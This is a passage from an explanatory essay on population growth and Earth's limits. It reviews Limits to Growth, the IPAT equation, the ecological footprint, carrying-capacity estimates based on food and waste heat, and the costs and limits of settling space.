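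*The Limits to Growth* also tested ways to prevent the collapse its model projected. Doubling the resources let industry grow for longer, until pollution rather than resource depletion caused a collapse. Even with abundant energy, recycling, cleaner factories, higher crop yields and reliable birth control, growth ended before 2100. The model reached lasting stability only when population and industrial capital were also held constant. The book concluded that technology postponed the limit, and it recommended deliberately ending growth.

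Critics at the University of Sussex replied in *Models of Doom* (1973) that the collapse in World3 depended on how the model represented technology. Most improvements in World3 happen only once. Crop yields, for example, double and then stop rising. When the critics instead let resource discovery, recycling and pollution control improve by one or two percent every year, the collapse disappeared for as long as the improvements continued. World3 therefore cannot be used to settle whether technology can keep pace, because the user assumes an answer when choosing between one-time improvements and continuing exponential ones.

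Several researchers have compared the runs with later data. Graham Turner, an Australian physicist, found in 2008 that thirty years of data followed the standard run fairly well. In 2021 the sustainability analyst Gaya Herrington compared data on ten variables, including population, food, industrial output and pollution, with four of the runs. The run with doubled resources and the run with many new technologies fitted best, and the stabilised world fitted worst. Growth ends at about the present time in both of the best-fitting runs, but only the one with doubled resources then collapses. In 2023 Arjuna Nebel and colleagues adjusted the model's parameters to match the data. The peaks were higher and slightly later than in the 1972 version, but collapse still followed.

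The model's good fit so far is little evidence for the collapse, because growth continues until the early twenty-first century in nearly all the runs, whether or not they later collapse. The next ten or fifteen years will be a much better test, although even a decline might have another cause. For instance, the World Bank expects oil supply to fall by 5.2% in 2026 because of war in the Middle East, not depletion.

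### Impact = population × affluence × technology

Ecological accounts measure the pressure that people put on the environment directly. In the early 1970s Ehrlich and Holdren, later his partner in the wager, expressed this pressure as

I = P × A × T

where I is environmental impact, P is population, A is affluence (the goods and services each person consumes) and T is technology, meaning the impact of producing each unit of those goods. For small changes, the growth rates add up. If population grows by 1% a year and consumption per person by 2%, technology has to reduce the impact of each unit by about 3% a year just to keep the total constant. That means halving it every 23 years or so, for as long as the growth lasts.

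Between 1990 and 2024, world population grew by about half and carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels grew by about two thirds. Output per person also rose considerably, so emissions per unit of output must have fallen by more than a third. Technology improved, but too slowly to offset the growth in population and output per person.

The equation is true by definition, because T is whatever makes the two sides equal, so it cannot establish how much damage an additional person causes. Suppose one billion rich people emit ten tonnes of carbon dioxide each and four billion poor people emit one tonne each, for a total of 14 billion tonnes. If the poor population grows by a billion, total population rises by 20% but emissions rise by only 7%. On world averages, affluence or technology would appear to have improved, although nobody had changed how they live. The equation works better for a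 group of people with similar habits than for the whole world.

### The ecological footprint

The ecological footprint, which Mathis Wackernagel and William Rees developed in the 1990s, measures human demand on nature as an area. It adds up the cropland, pasture, forest, fishing grounds and built-up land that people use, plus the forest that would be needed to absorb their carbon dioxide. Analysts compare the total with biocapacity, the planet's productive area. By this account, humanity's footprint has exceeded biocapacity since 1970 and is now about 1.7 times as large. People can do this for a time by running down stocks, as when they fell trees faster than they grow, and by letting waste build up in the air.

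Carbon makes up about 60% of the footprint. Without it, people would use only about 0.7 of an Earth, so the whole excess over one Earth comes from carbon dioxide that no forest absorbs. Critics have objected that this turns an energy problem into an imaginary shortage of land. But the other parts of the footprint may be too low, because if farmers exhaust their soil or drain an aquifer to raise this year's yield, the footprint includes the good harvest but not the damage. Its defenders therefore treat a footprint below one Earth as necessary for sustainability but not sufficient.

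### A sustainable population of 2.5 billion

*Earth has surpassed its sustainable human carrying capacity* (Bradshaw, Judge and colleagues, 2026), the most ambitious recent estimate, combines the ecological footprint with United Nations and other figures for world population in every year from 1800 to 2023. Its co-authors included Ehrlich, who died that March, and Wackernagel. Population Matters, a British charity that campaigns for a smaller population, gave the project some support.

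For each year they calculated the growth rate, r, and compared it with the population, N. Until 1949 the growth rate rose as population rose, which ecologists call facilitation and which is also what Kremer's model of invention predicts. The relationship broke down in the 1950s. From 1962 the growth rate fell as population rose, along a line close to

r = 0.0285 − 0.0024·N

with N in billions. The line accounts for 95% of the variation in growth rates since 1962, against 49% for the earlier one. Extending it to zero growth gives a maximum population of 11.7 to 12.4 billion, between 2067 and 2076. The shift began in the late 1950s or early 1960s in Europe, North America, Latin America and eastern Asia, but not until 2010 in sub-Saharan Africa. Hunger and disease did not cause it, since life expectancy rose throughout the period. Growth slowed because women had fewer children.

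The authors consider the maximum population unsustainable because people can reach it only by consuming fossil fuels and other stocks. They put the sustainable number near 2.5 billion and derive this figure in two ways. One uses the highest growth rate of the facilitation phase, 1.1% a year around 1930, and associates it with a population of 2.47 billion. But about two billion people were alive in 1930, and 2.47 billion is closer to the number in 1949. More importantly, the calculation uses no data on soil, water or energy. A population can grow fastest at a size far below or far above what its environment can support indefinitely.

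The other derivation does use resources. Eight billion people use 1.7 Earths, so at the same footprint per person, a target of half an Earth allows 8 × 0.5/1.7, or about 2.35 billion people. But this result depends on the chosen target and on carbon's large share of the footprint, as the following recalculation shows.

| Share of the Earth people may use | Population at today's footprint (billions) | Population with no carbon footprint (billions) |
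|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.4 | 5.7 |
| 0.7 | 3.3 | 8.0 |
| 1.0 | 4.7 | 11.4 |

The last column is optimistic because it leaves out the land that solar farms and biofuels take up. Even so, changing the energy supply alters the result about as much as halving the population would. The paper is right that, at today's consumption and with today's fuels, eight billion people are living partly by drawing down natural stocks. But it does not establish a fixed number of people that the planet can support regardless of how they live.

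### Haubrock's comment and the reply

P. J. Haubrock raised seven objections in the same journal. The most important is that growth slowed because of the demographic transition, the shift from high death and birth rates to low ones, so the slowdown is not evidence of an overfull planet. He also objected to fitting a fixed curve to a changing species, to treating the world total as a measure of crowding, and to correlating population with temperature when both were rising anyway. He considered the paper's sustainable population figure a value judgement, thought the paper focused too much on population, and found its title stronger than the evidence justified.

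Bradshaw, Judge and colleagues responded in July 2026 in *Reply to comment on 'Global human population has surpassed Earth's sustainable carrying capacity'*. They argue that the demographic transition is a description rather than an explanation, and that it does not predict a nearly straight line. Wealth alone does not explain falling fertility either. The Indian state of Kerala had about 1.8 children per woman by 1991 despite modest incomes, while rich Saudi Arabia averaged nearly 5.8 between 1980 and 2000. Bradshaw and colleagues deny that they inferred from slower growth alone that the population had exceeded carrying capacity. They say that population size can affect births indirectly, through institutions, the cost of raising children or people's perceptions of crowding.

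Haubrock has the stronger argument about causes. The authors themselves credit Kerala's low fertility to education, health services and the position of women, none of which is a shortage of resources. If every influence on family size counts as feedback from population, the idea of feedback explains very little. The straight line doesn't settle the question either. World population has risen by roughly 80 million a year since the 1960s, so anything else that changed steadily over those years, such as girls' schooling or access to contraception, would also form a straight line when plotted against population.

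On some other points, the two sides are closer than the reply's tone suggests. Bradshaw and colleagues agree that correlations between rising trends can mislead, and present theirs as supporting evidence rather than proof of cause. They also accept that a sustainable population depends on judgements about consumption, equality and risk. They call the choice between targets of 0.5 and 0.7 of an Earth inconsequential because either would leave today's population too large. That is true at today's footprint, but the choice changes the supposedly sustainable population by almost a billion people.

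### Damage without a price

Metals can stay cheap while the ecological deficit grows because prices reflect the difficulty of obtaining metal better than they reflect the harm done to everyone else. The buyer of a tonne of copper pays for the miners' wages, the machinery and the diesel. Unless a law requires it, neither the buyer nor the seller pays for the carbon dioxide from the diesel, the sulphur from the smelter or the river that the waste poisons. As the best ores run out, a company can dig up more rock with larger machines and keep its price steady while doing more damage.

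Ehrlich knew that metals were a poor measure of his main worry, and according to Environmental History's *Remembering Paul Ehrlich*, he would have preferred to bet on something environmental. In 1995 he and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider proposed a new wager on other indicators, but Simon refused. Kirchner reports mixed results for their indicators and large improvements in the measures of human welfare that Simon preferred. These results are compatible, because people can become healthier and richer for decades while the atmosphere changes.

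Simon's mechanism can work on pollution once polluters have to pay. From 1995 the United States required many power stations to hold a tradable permit for each ton of sulphur dioxide they emitted. Companies switched to low-sulphur coal and fitted scrubbers, at a much lower cost than industry had predicted. Later rules and cheap natural gas pushed emissions down further, and they are now more than 90% below their 1990 level. The incentive to cut carbon dioxide is still weak. Carbon taxes and permit schemes cover little more than a quarter of the world's greenhouse gas emissions, and many charge only a few dollars a tonne.

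## How many people one planet could hold

People could stop burning the fuels that emit carbon dioxide and still grow in number, but other limits would remain, however clean the technology. In 1679 Antoni van Leeuwenhoek, the Dutch pioneer of the microscope, made the first known estimate of how many people the Earth could support. He supposed that all the world's land could be as crowded as Holland, and arrived at 13.4 billion. Scientists have published more than 60 estimates, ranging from under one billion to over 1,000 billion, according to the Fields Institute's *How Many People Can the Earth Support?* The estimates differ so much mainly because scientists consider different limits and assume different standards of living.

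### Food from all the land

Von Hoerner, the astronomer who calculated in 1972 that population would become infinite in 2026, also estimated the most people that farming could feed. He assumed that farmers irrigated all the land on every continent, planted it with wheat, harvested three tonnes per hectare and wasted nothing. Three tonnes of wheat contain about 11 million kilocalories, and a person eating 2,500 a day needs about 0.9 million a year. One hectare would feed 12 people, and all the land together would feed about 180 billion, nearly 22 times the present population. His yield now looks low, since Indian wheat farmers average about 3.5 tonnes, but his land area is far too generous because it includes Antarctica and the Sahara.

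In 1967 the Dutch agronomist C. T. de Wit based his estimate on sunlight instead of wheat. According to Goff's *Theoretical Limits to Growth*, de Wit divided the land into bands of latitude, estimated how much plants could grow in each, and found enough food for 1.022 trillion people. That total fits the assumption that people can eat a quarter of what plants make by photosynthesis. Goff instead describes it as turning a quarter of the incoming sunlight into food, which would feed some forty times as many people. De Wit's *Plant Production* (1968) put potential photosynthesis at 78 tonnes of plant material per hectare per year, averaged over the world. A quarter of that feeds about 78 people per hectare, more than six times as many as von Hoerner's wheat.

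De Wit did not think people could farm the whole planet this way. He ruled out the sea because fish are several steps up the food chain from the plankton that capture the light, and because nobody could fertilise so much water. Farmers cultivated 11% of the land, and he thought they could reclaim another 7%. But if they reached the potential yield on only a quarter of this farmland, they could feed 30 billion people.

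The highest recent estimate comes from *Humanity's Fundamental Environmental Limits* (2020), by Binder and three co-authors. They modelled a managed world in which people share water and nutrients with the plants they eat. According to Wikenigma's *Human population limits*, they found that the Earth could support more than 200 billion people with existing technology, and tens of trillions with ideal technology. Sunlight for photosynthesis runs short before nutrients do, although phosphorus could become the limit if technology improves only partway. The large gap between their two figures is plausible, because even de Wit's trillion people would eat only about half a percent of the energy in the sunlight that reaches the land. But the model leaves no room for wild animals, and with ten trillion people, each would have about 13 square metres of land to live and grow food on.

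### Diet, forests and living space

Most of these totals assume that people eat plants. A cow uses most of the energy in its feed to stay alive, so a field of animal feed supports far fewer people than a field of grain. In 1967, the economist Colin Clark estimated that the Earth could feed 147 billion people on a bare cereal diet, but only 47 billion on an American one (Heilig 1993, *How Many People Can Be Fed on Earth?*). According to the blog Reflective Disequilibrium, 56 billion is plausible with roughly current technology if people become vegetarian, waste less food, extend cropland and farm everywhere as productively as the best countries do.

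Keeping forests also lowers the total. *Harvesting the sun* (Franck, von Bloh and colleagues, 2011) simulated the most productive crops on each part of a global grid. In the model, the world could feed 282 billion people if farmers used all the land, but 150 billion if they spared the rainforests and the northern evergreen forests. With crops grown where they were in 2005, the simulated harvest could feed 11.4 billion.

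Living space makes the biggest difference. Each of de Wit's trillion people needs only about 130 square metres of cropland, half the area of a tennis court. If each person also needs 750 square metres for housing, roads, workplaces and parks, the land needed per person rises almost sevenfold. The table gives de Wit's totals and those of Franck and colleagues, in billions of people, and adds a hypothetical case in which food takes up no land.

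| Basis of the estimate | No space set aside | 750 m² per person | 1,500 m² per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best present crops (Franck and colleagues) | 282 | 89 | 54 |
| Potential photosynthesis (de Wit) | 1,022 | 146 | 79 |
| Food that needs no land | no limit | 175 | 87 |

Once yields are high, even perfect food technology would add little to the number of people Earth could hold unless people also accepted less space. Tall buildings and floating cities could provide some extra space, but they would use more materials and energy. If population grew by 1% a year from today, it would reach von Hoerner's limit in about 310 years and de Wit's figure of one trillion in about 480.

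### Why clean energy still warms the planet

Cheap fusion power might remove the limit on food by lighting indoor farms stacked a hundred storeys high, but nearly all the energy that people use ends up as heat. A motor warms its bearings and the surrounding air, a lamp warms the walls that absorb its light, and a computer turns almost all its electricity into heat. Fusion, fission and fossil fuels all release energy that would otherwise have stayed in the fuel, so they add to the heat that the planet receives from the sun.

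The Earth loses heat only by radiating it into space. The amount it radiates rises with the fourth power of its temperature, measured from absolute zero. If people release more heat, the surface warms until the Earth radiates the extra heat away, even if nobody emits any carbon dioxide.

The calculation starts with sunlight, which delivers 1,360 watts per square metre to a surface facing the sun. Averaged over the whole globe, including the night side, this comes to 340 watts. The Earth reflects about 30%, leaving 238 watts to warm it. If Q is the extra heat from human activity in watts per square metre, T is the present average temperature of 288 kelvin (15°C) and ΔT is the warming, the balance requires

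1 + Q/238 = (1 + ΔT/T)⁴

For 1°C of warming, ΔT/T is 1/288, or about 0.35%. Radiated power depends on the fourth power of temperature, so it rises by about four times that percentage. Q must therefore be about 1.4% of 238, or 3.3 watts per square metre. Over the Earth's whole surface, that is 1.7 × 10¹⁵ watts.

*Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) reports that the world used about 180,000 terawatt-hours of energy in 2022, an average of 0.04 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface. Human greenhouse gas emissions trap about 2.7 watts per square metre, so waste heat is a negligible cause of warming today. Energy use would have to rise about 83-fold for its waste heat to warm the planet by 1°C. At a constant growth rate, this would take ln(83) divided by that rate.

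| Yearly growth in energy use | Years to 1°C | Years to 6°C | Years to 42°C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 440 | 620 | 840 |
| 2% | 220 | 310 | 420 |
| 7% | 63 | 89 | 120 |

The last two columns use Balbi and Lingam's danger points. Rapid warming of about 6°C might be enough to make ecosystems collapse worldwide. At about 42°C, the planet could start losing its water to space.

The equation is crude because it leaves out effects such as the extra water vapour in warmer air, which traps more heat. When Balbi and Lingam compared it with climate simulations of the United States and western Europe, it gave 0.36°C of warming, while the simulations gave 0.44 to 0.54°C. But such errors barely change the dates. If waste heat warmed the planet three times as much as the equation implies, 2% growth would cause the first degree of warming only 55 years sooner.

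### Von Hoerner's 82 years

Von Hoerner did a similar calculation for 1972. He allowed 1°C of warming, put the limit at 317 times the energy use of the time, and found that the world would reach it in 82 years, in 2054. His limit was slightly too high, because he counted all the sunlight that strikes the Earth, including the part it reflects. His bigger mistake was to apply a growth rate of 7% a year to the whole world, when his own table gives that rate for Western energy consumption.

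At 7% a year, energy use would have grown 33-fold by 2022. Instead it roughly tripled, growing by a little over 2% a year. About two thirds of this growth came from population growth and the rest from higher energy use per person. If energy use kept growing at 2% a year from its 2022 level, it would reach von Hoerner's limit around 2250, about two centuries later than he predicted. That is a serious forecasting error, but a short delay for a limit he thought would constrain every civilisation.

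### Solar power, efficiency and sunshades

Solar power adds less heat than fusion because most of the sunlight that strikes the ground turns into heat anyway. A panel warms the planet only by absorbing light that the surface would have reflected. By Balbi and Lingam's formula, perfectly black and perfectly efficient panels would add about 0.3 watts of heat for every watt of power. Real panels convert about a fifth of the light, so they need five times the area and could add 1.5 watts on equally reflective ground, though much less on a dark roof. Sunlight is also finite. Perfect panels covering all land and sea would provide about 8,400 times today's energy use, and demand growing by 2% a year would exceed that in about 450 years.

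Greater efficiency would also postpone the limit. If every machine did the same work with a tenth of the energy, 2% growth would use up the gain in 115 years. After that, waste heat would hold steady only if efficiency kept improving as fast as the amount of work grew.

People might also cool the planet with reflective particles in the air or sunshades in space. If they blocked all sunlight, they could release as much heat as the Earth now absorbs from the sun without warming it, but they would have to grow all their food under lamps. That much heat is about 5,900 times present energy use, and growth of 2% a year would reach it roughly 210 years after the one-degree limit. Balbi and Lingam conclude that a civilisation whose energy use keeps growing must eventually stop that growth, move much of its energy use off the planet or die out.

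### Fremlin's sealed planet

The British physicist John Fremlin took this reasoning to its extreme in *New Scientist* in 1964. He assumed that the population, then about three billion, would keep doubling every 37 years and that engineers would solve every problem they could. Time magazine reported that he thought people could feed themselves for the first 260 years by exterminating land wildlife, giving up meat, farming every available space and harvesting the sea efficiently. If they then replaced marine wildlife with edible plankton, the population could double three more times, reaching three trillion in 2334.

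After that, the difficulty was getting rid of heat. In Fremlin's final stage, people seal the planet under an outer shell and pump their heat up to it, because a hotter surface radiates much more. Goff puts the resulting population at 60 quadrillion (6 × 10¹⁶) after 890 years, or 120 people per square metre of the Earth's surface, including the oceans. Each body gives off about 100 watts, so they would release 12,000 watts per square metre, about fifty times what the planet absorbs from the sun. Even with ideal heat pumps, the shell would have to be about 600°C, hot enough to glow dull red.

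In *Environmental thermodynamic limitations on global human population*, Badescu and Cathcart set stricter temperature limits and estimated that Earth could hold 0.3 to 1.7 quadrillion people without such engineering. According to Goff, planetary heat pumps would raise their estimate to between 1.6 and 4 quadrillion, which would allow only 74 more years of growth if the population doubled every 37 years.

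Both calculations include body heat but not heat from machines. Goff cites an estimate that Americans use about 11,000 watts of energy per person, or 110 times the heat of a human body. If everybody used that much from sources that add heat, the Earth could hold about 150 billion people before it warmed by 1°C. At today's world average of 2,600 watts, it could hold about 660 billion.

### Survival and good living

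These figures are upper limits on how many people could survive, and most of the researchers who calculated them did not recommend approaching them. Franck and colleagues warn that in their scenarios humankind "may only vegetate on this planet". The 2.5 billion people that Bradshaw and colleagues consider sustainable is instead an estimate of how many could live roughly as people do now without depleting natural stocks. Heilig compares carrying capacity to a pipe that narrows in stages, as technology, ecology, economics and politics each lower the limit set by sunlight. He thought the world could feed 12 to 14 billion people with careful farming and sound policy, and that war, bad prices and poor schooling probably restricted food production more than nature did.

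Marchetti (1978), in *On 10¹²*, was far more hopeful, arguing that Earth could support a trillion people indefinitely, with luxuries as well as necessities, if engineers managed its environment. Such estimates depend heavily on the technology one assumes. With a trillion people, the one-degree limit would allow each person about 1,700 watts of added heat, less than the average person uses now. They would therefore need more efficient machines, power that adds little heat, or deliberate cooling.

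Von Hoerner thought that crowding was a more urgent problem than food or heat, and that humanity had already passed the limit. He suggested that population might need to fall to an eighth of its size or less. He relied on experiments in which crowded cats fought constantly and crowded rats neglected their young, but these are weak evidence about people, who can build walls, make laws and move away. He also noted that in 1960 more than half of Americans lived on 0.7% of the country's land, although they had room to spread out. Crowding can make life worse, but his evidence does not establish a maximum density.

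### Energy use per person

The best reply to the heat argument is that people do not want ever more energy. A household that already has a warm home, a refrigerator and a car has little use for more of them. In the United States, energy use per person peaked at about 12,000 watts in the 1970s and is now a little over 9,000. In Britain it has fallen by about a third since 2000. Cars, boilers and factories became more efficient, and people spent more of their growing incomes on services. Some of the fall occurred because rich countries now import goods that other countries use energy to make, but imports do not account for most of it.

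In a 2024 study, Ravi Kopparapu and colleagues applied this idea to 30 billion people with a high standard of living. They found that this population would need far less energy than the Earth receives from the sun, according to Centauri Dreams. Even if each person used 11,000 watts, all from fusion, the waste heat would warm the planet by only about 0.2°C. On this view, a civilisation may never have a reason to use most of the energy available to it.

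Even if energy use per person levels off, total energy use can still grow with population. If everyone used 10,000 watts and population grew by 1% a year from today's 8.3 billion, the world would reach the one-degree limit in about 300 years. That is sooner than the 440 years in the table, because bringing everyone up to a rich country's energy use nearly quadruples the total before population grows at all. If population also stopped growing, waste heat would stay well below the limit. Energy use per person could still rise again, though, because household demand for appliances doesn't limit new uses of electricity such as data centres.

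## What settling the solar system would add

A growing population could exceed Earth's limits on land, food and heat by moving people and industry off the planet. The idea is older than Malthus's essay. According to The Space Review's *Planetary demographics and space colonization*, the Danish clergyman Otto Diederich Lütken wrote in 1758 about settling other planets to relieve population pressure, though he recognised that nobody had yet invented a way to get there.

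People who propose space settlement as an answer to population growth may mean that enough people could leave to stop Earth from filling up, which would take an enormous number of ships. Or they may mean that a few could leave and multiply elsewhere while Earth stays as full as before, which would take far fewer ships but a great deal of building material and energy.

### Shipping off 190,000 people a day

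World population still grows by roughly 70 million a year, or about 190,000 people a day. That many people would have to leave Earth every day for emigration alone to hold its population constant. According to *Who Is In Space* (Sandlin and Barrett, 2026), 781 people had flown to space by April 2026, which is about the number Earth adds every six minutes.

Rockets carried a record 3,194 tonnes of payload into orbit in 2025, in 321 successful launches, according to astronomer Jonathan McDowell's *Satellite statistics* (Jonathan's Space Pages). That is the weight of about 53,000 people averaging 60 kilograms each, not counting seats, air or spacecraft. The world's population grows by that many people in less than seven hours. Kadoa's *SpaceX has launched more mass than the rest of the world combined* (2026) attributes 68% of the 2025 total to Starlink, SpaceX's network of internet satellites.

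Passengers need a cabin, food and air. SpaceX's present capsule weighs about three tonnes per person with a crew of four, so allowing one tonne per emigrant is optimistic. SpaceX designed its newest rocket, Starship, to carry 100 tonnes to orbit, or 100 people at one tonne each. Sending up 190,000 people a day would take 1,900 launches a day, or about one every 45 seconds.

SpaceX's share prospectus, *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), cites an older NASA estimate of about $2,700 per kilogram for the launch cost of its Falcon 9 rocket, against a historical average of $18,500. The company hopes Starship will cut the historical figure by 99%. At one tonne per emigrant, these prices give the following costs.

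| Launch price per kilogram | Cost per emigrant | Yearly cost for 70 million emigrants |
|---|---|---|
| $18,500 (historical average) | $18.5 million | $1,300 trillion |
| $2,700 (Falcon 9) | $2.7 million | $190 trillion |
| $185 (SpaceX's aim) | $185,000 | $13 trillion |

The world produces roughly $120 trillion worth of goods and services a year. Even at SpaceX's target price, emigration would cost about a tenth of that, which would cover only the trip to low orbit. The emigrants would still need transport to their destination and somewhere to live.

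The target price depends on reusing the whole rocket many times, which SpaceX has only begun to attempt. Starship first reached orbit on 28 September 2026. On 14 November, the launch tower's mechanical arms caught a returning upper stage for the first time, but the booster came down in the Gulf of Mexico (Xinhua, *SpaceX completes 15th Starship flight test, spacecraft caught by launch tower*, 2026). The arms had made three earlier catches (Boyle, *Baby, She's Back! SpaceX Catches a Starship From Orbit for First Time*, 2026). SpaceX has never recovered both stages from a single flight.

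Launch capacity has grown quickly, however. By Kadoa's count, SpaceX carried 121 tonnes to orbit in 2019 and 2,330 in 2025, a nineteenfold increase in six years. If world capacity kept growing at that pace, it would reach 70 million tonnes a year in about two decades, but SpaceX's Falcon rockets are on course to carry less in 2026 than in 2025. Launching that much, about 190,000 tonnes a day, is physically possible. A perfectly efficient launcher would need only about 70 gigawatts, less than half a percent of the world's energy use. Real rockets need far more energy. A Starship burns roughly a thousand tonnes of methane per launch, so the 1,900 launches needed each day would use about a quarter of the world's natural gas production.

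Emigration has relieved crowded places before. Ireland had more than eight million people in 1841 and about half as many in 1911, partly because of famine but largely because young people left and had their children elsewhere. But Ireland was a small country with cheap passage to a large continent. Europe's population more than doubled during the century or so in which some 50 million Europeans moved overseas, although von Hoerner thought that emigration to America and Australia had solved Europe's crowding for a while.

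### Hardin's case against emigration

In *A migração interestelar e o problema da população*, the Portuguese translation of his article on interstellar migration, the biologist Garrett Hardin (1959) replied to people who preferred emigration to birth control. One was Monsignor Irving DeBlanc, an American Catholic official who, according to a news agency, favoured mass migration into space. Hardin thought that no other planet in the solar system was a suitable home, so he worked out the cost of going to Alpha Centauri, the nearest star system. The voyage would take 350 years, even on assumptions about nuclear engines that he considered fantastically optimistic.

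Hardin based his estimate of the cost of a starship on a nuclear submarine, the *Seawolf*, which weighed 3,000 tons and carried 100 men, or 60,000 pounds per man. At $50 a pound, a place on a similar starship would cost $3 million, which is more than $30 million in today's money. To send away the three million people it added each year, the United States would have had to spend twenty times its national income. World population was then growing by 123,000 people a day, and Hardin calculated that if Americans lived for a year on 18% of their usual income, they could save enough to send away one day's increase.

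These costs are less decisive than they seem, because they depend on how rich people are and where they are going. An economy that grows by 3% a year becomes about nineteen times larger in a century, and a voyage to Mars takes months rather than centuries. Hardin's argument about life on board applies however rich people are. A starship leaves with a fixed amount of room, air and food, so its passengers could have children only to replace those who died. For ten generations, people who had left Earth because they rejected limits on births would have to obey this far stricter limit, along with strict control of marriage and most other social relations.

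A huge number of people would live under these rules. World population was then growing by about 1.7% a year. If the whole increase were sent away each year, the ships would be carrying six times Earth's population when the first one arrived after 350 years. At today's growth rate, they would be carrying about three times Earth's population.

Hardin also expected emigration to leave the problem on Earth, because only people willing to restrict their families would be fit to travel, and the unwilling would stay and raise the next generation. He thought this would happen whether the difference between the two groups was biological or social. That is plausible for a voyage of ten generations, but passengers on a short trip to Mars would not need to be chosen for their willingness to have few children.

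### O'Neill's rotating habitats

Gerard O'Neill, a physicist at Princeton University, proposed that settlers live inside artificial worlds instead of on planets. In 1969 he asked some of his first-year students whether a planet's surface was the best place for a growing industrial civilisation, and their calculations persuaded him that it was not. A planet has a fixed surface area and strong gravity, and half of it is always in the dark. He published the proposal in *Physics Today* in 1974 and in a book, *The High Frontier*, two years later.

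His largest design was a pair of cylinders, each 32 kilometres long and 6.4 kilometres across. People would live on the inner surface, on three long strips of land separated by three strips of window, and mirrors outside would reflect sunlight in. The cylinders would spin, so that the floor pushed on people's feet as the ground does on Earth. For a cylinder of radius R to imitate Earth's gravity g, each turn must take

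T = 2π√(R/g)

With R at 3,200 metres and g at 9.8 metres per second squared, T is about 114 seconds.

O'Neill planned to begin with a much smaller habitat for 10,000 people, which he thought could be ready as early as 1988. Larger ones would follow in 1996 and 2002, and by 2008 the largest could house up to 20 million. The first habitat would weigh about half a million tonnes, eleven times the total payload that rockets have launched since 1957. Nearly all of the material would come from the Moon, because a tonne needs only about a twentieth as much energy to escape the Moon's gravity as to escape Earth's. An electromagnetic track would throw the material into space without rockets. SpaceX now says it intends to build a similar launcher on the Moon.

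Nobody has built even the smallest of these habitats, and no crew has lived for long in rotating quarters. O'Neill's schedule depended on cheap and frequent Space Shuttle flights, which turned out to be expensive and rare, so the missed dates do not refute the design.

The best feature of his plan is that habitats can multiply. Malthus's farmers had to work poorer and poorer land, but the inhabitants of a space habitat could use the same asteroids and sunlight to build another one just as good. If the inhabitants of each habitat built another every twenty years, living space would double every twenty years. It would grow exponentially at about 3.5% a year, faster than human populations usually do, until the material or the sunlight ran out.

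A habitat also avoids part of the problem Hardin raised. Its residents live in a sealed container, like the crew of a starship, but they can have large families as long as people keep building new habitats nearby. When building stops, they have to limit births, as the crew would.

### A trillion people in space

Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon and owner of the rocket company Blue Origin, attended Princeton while O'Neill taught there. In a 2019 talk he revived O'Neill's proposal for cylinders and described a future with a trillion people in the solar system, including a thousand Mozarts and a thousand Einsteins. He argued that if energy use keeps growing by 3% a year, people will have to cover Earth with solar panels within a few centuries, and will then have to choose between rationing on Earth and growth in space.

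The solar system could supply a trillion people with material and energy. In 1975 a NASA summer study designed a ring-shaped habitat for 10,000 people that weighed about ten million tonnes, or 1,000 tonnes per person, nearly all of it radiation shielding. At this rate a trillion people would need about 0.04% of the material in the asteroid belt, the band of rocky bodies between Mars and Jupiter. If each person used 10,000 watts, together they would release about six times the heat needed to warm Earth by one degree, but they would use only one part in 40 billion of the Sun's output.

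Harry Jones, an engineer at NASA's Ames Research Center, makes a similar case for expansion in *Future Exponential Economic Growth in Space*. He notes that Earth catches only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light, while a disc as wide as the Moon's orbit would catch 3,640 times as much. He argues that science, art and technology depend on how many people take part in them, so a much larger civilisation would advance much faster. This applies Simon and Kremer's reasoning on a larger scale, and like theirs, his argument is weaker if ideas get harder to find.

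Bezos wants heavy industry to move into space so that Earth can become mainly a place to live, with some light industry. Moving industry could relieve Earth far more cheaply than moving people, because machines need no food or air. SpaceX plans to put data centres in orbit as early as 2028, where they would radiate their waste heat directly into space. Industries that make heavy goods for customers on Earth would gain less, because they would have to ship the goods down.

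SpaceX plans to settle people mainly on Mars. According to Fortune's *SpaceX finally files IPO prospectus* (2026), one condition for a share award to vest is that the company establish a permanent colony there with at least a million inhabitants. Earth's population grows by a million in a little over five days, so the colony would not noticeably reduce crowding on Earth. But if the colony's population grew by 2% a year, it would match Earth's present 8.3 billion in about 450 years without further immigration. It is uncertain whether it could grow that fast, because no woman has carried a pregnancy in Mars's gravity, which is 38% of Earth's, and many countries have birth rates too low to sustain their populations even in comfortable conditions.

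### How long the solar system would last

In 1960 the physicist Freeman Dyson suggested that a growing civilisation might eventually surround its star and use all of its light. In his example, people would take Jupiter apart and build a shell around the Sun from the pieces. He meant a swarm of separate objects, because a rigid shell would be unstable, but both versions are now called Dyson shells.

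Von Hoerner calculated how long such a shell would meet the needs of a growing population. The Sun is about 23,500 Earth radii away, and a sphere's area grows with the square of its radius, so a shell at that distance would have about 550 million times the Earth's surface. At 2% growth a year, people would fill it to Earth's density in 1,000 years. The gain in energy would be much larger, since the Sun gives out 60 trillion times as much power as people used in 1972. But at von Hoerner's growth rate of 7% a year, energy use would reach the Sun's whole output in only 450 years.

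The same calculation from today's figures starts with 8.3 billion people, who together use about 2 × 10¹³ watts. The table assumes energy use per person stays the same, so total energy use grows only as fast as population.

| Limit | Increase over today | Years at 2% | Years at 1% | Years at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A second Earth | 2 times | 35 | 69 | 690 |
| Bezos's trillion people | 120 times | 240 | 480 | 4,800 |
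| Habitats from the whole asteroid belt, 1,000 tonnes per person | 290,000 times | 630 | 1,260 | 12,600 |
| Living area of a Dyson shell | 5.5 × 10⁸ times | 1,010 | 2,010 | 20,100 |
| All the Sun's energy | 1.9 × 10¹³ times | 1,530 | 3,060 | 30,600 |

Because population and energy use grow at the same rate, living area now runs out before energy does, the reverse of von Hoerner's result. People could gain more area by building many floors, so the Sun's energy is the firmer limit. At 1% growth, they would be using half of the Sun's output after almost 3,000 years and would need all of it 69 years later.

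All these times assume construction keeps up with demand. Dyson estimated that taking Jupiter apart would require as much energy as the Sun gives off in 800 years, although a calculation from Jupiter's gravity alone gives about 200 years. Either way, a population growing 2% a year would use up a large part of its 1,010 years before the shell was complete.

O'Neill knew his habitats would only postpone the limit. He estimated that at the growth rate of the 1970s, people would use up the asteroid belt in about 500 years and could gain another 500 from the moons of the outer planets. He hoped growth would slow long before then.

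### What settlers and Earth would gain

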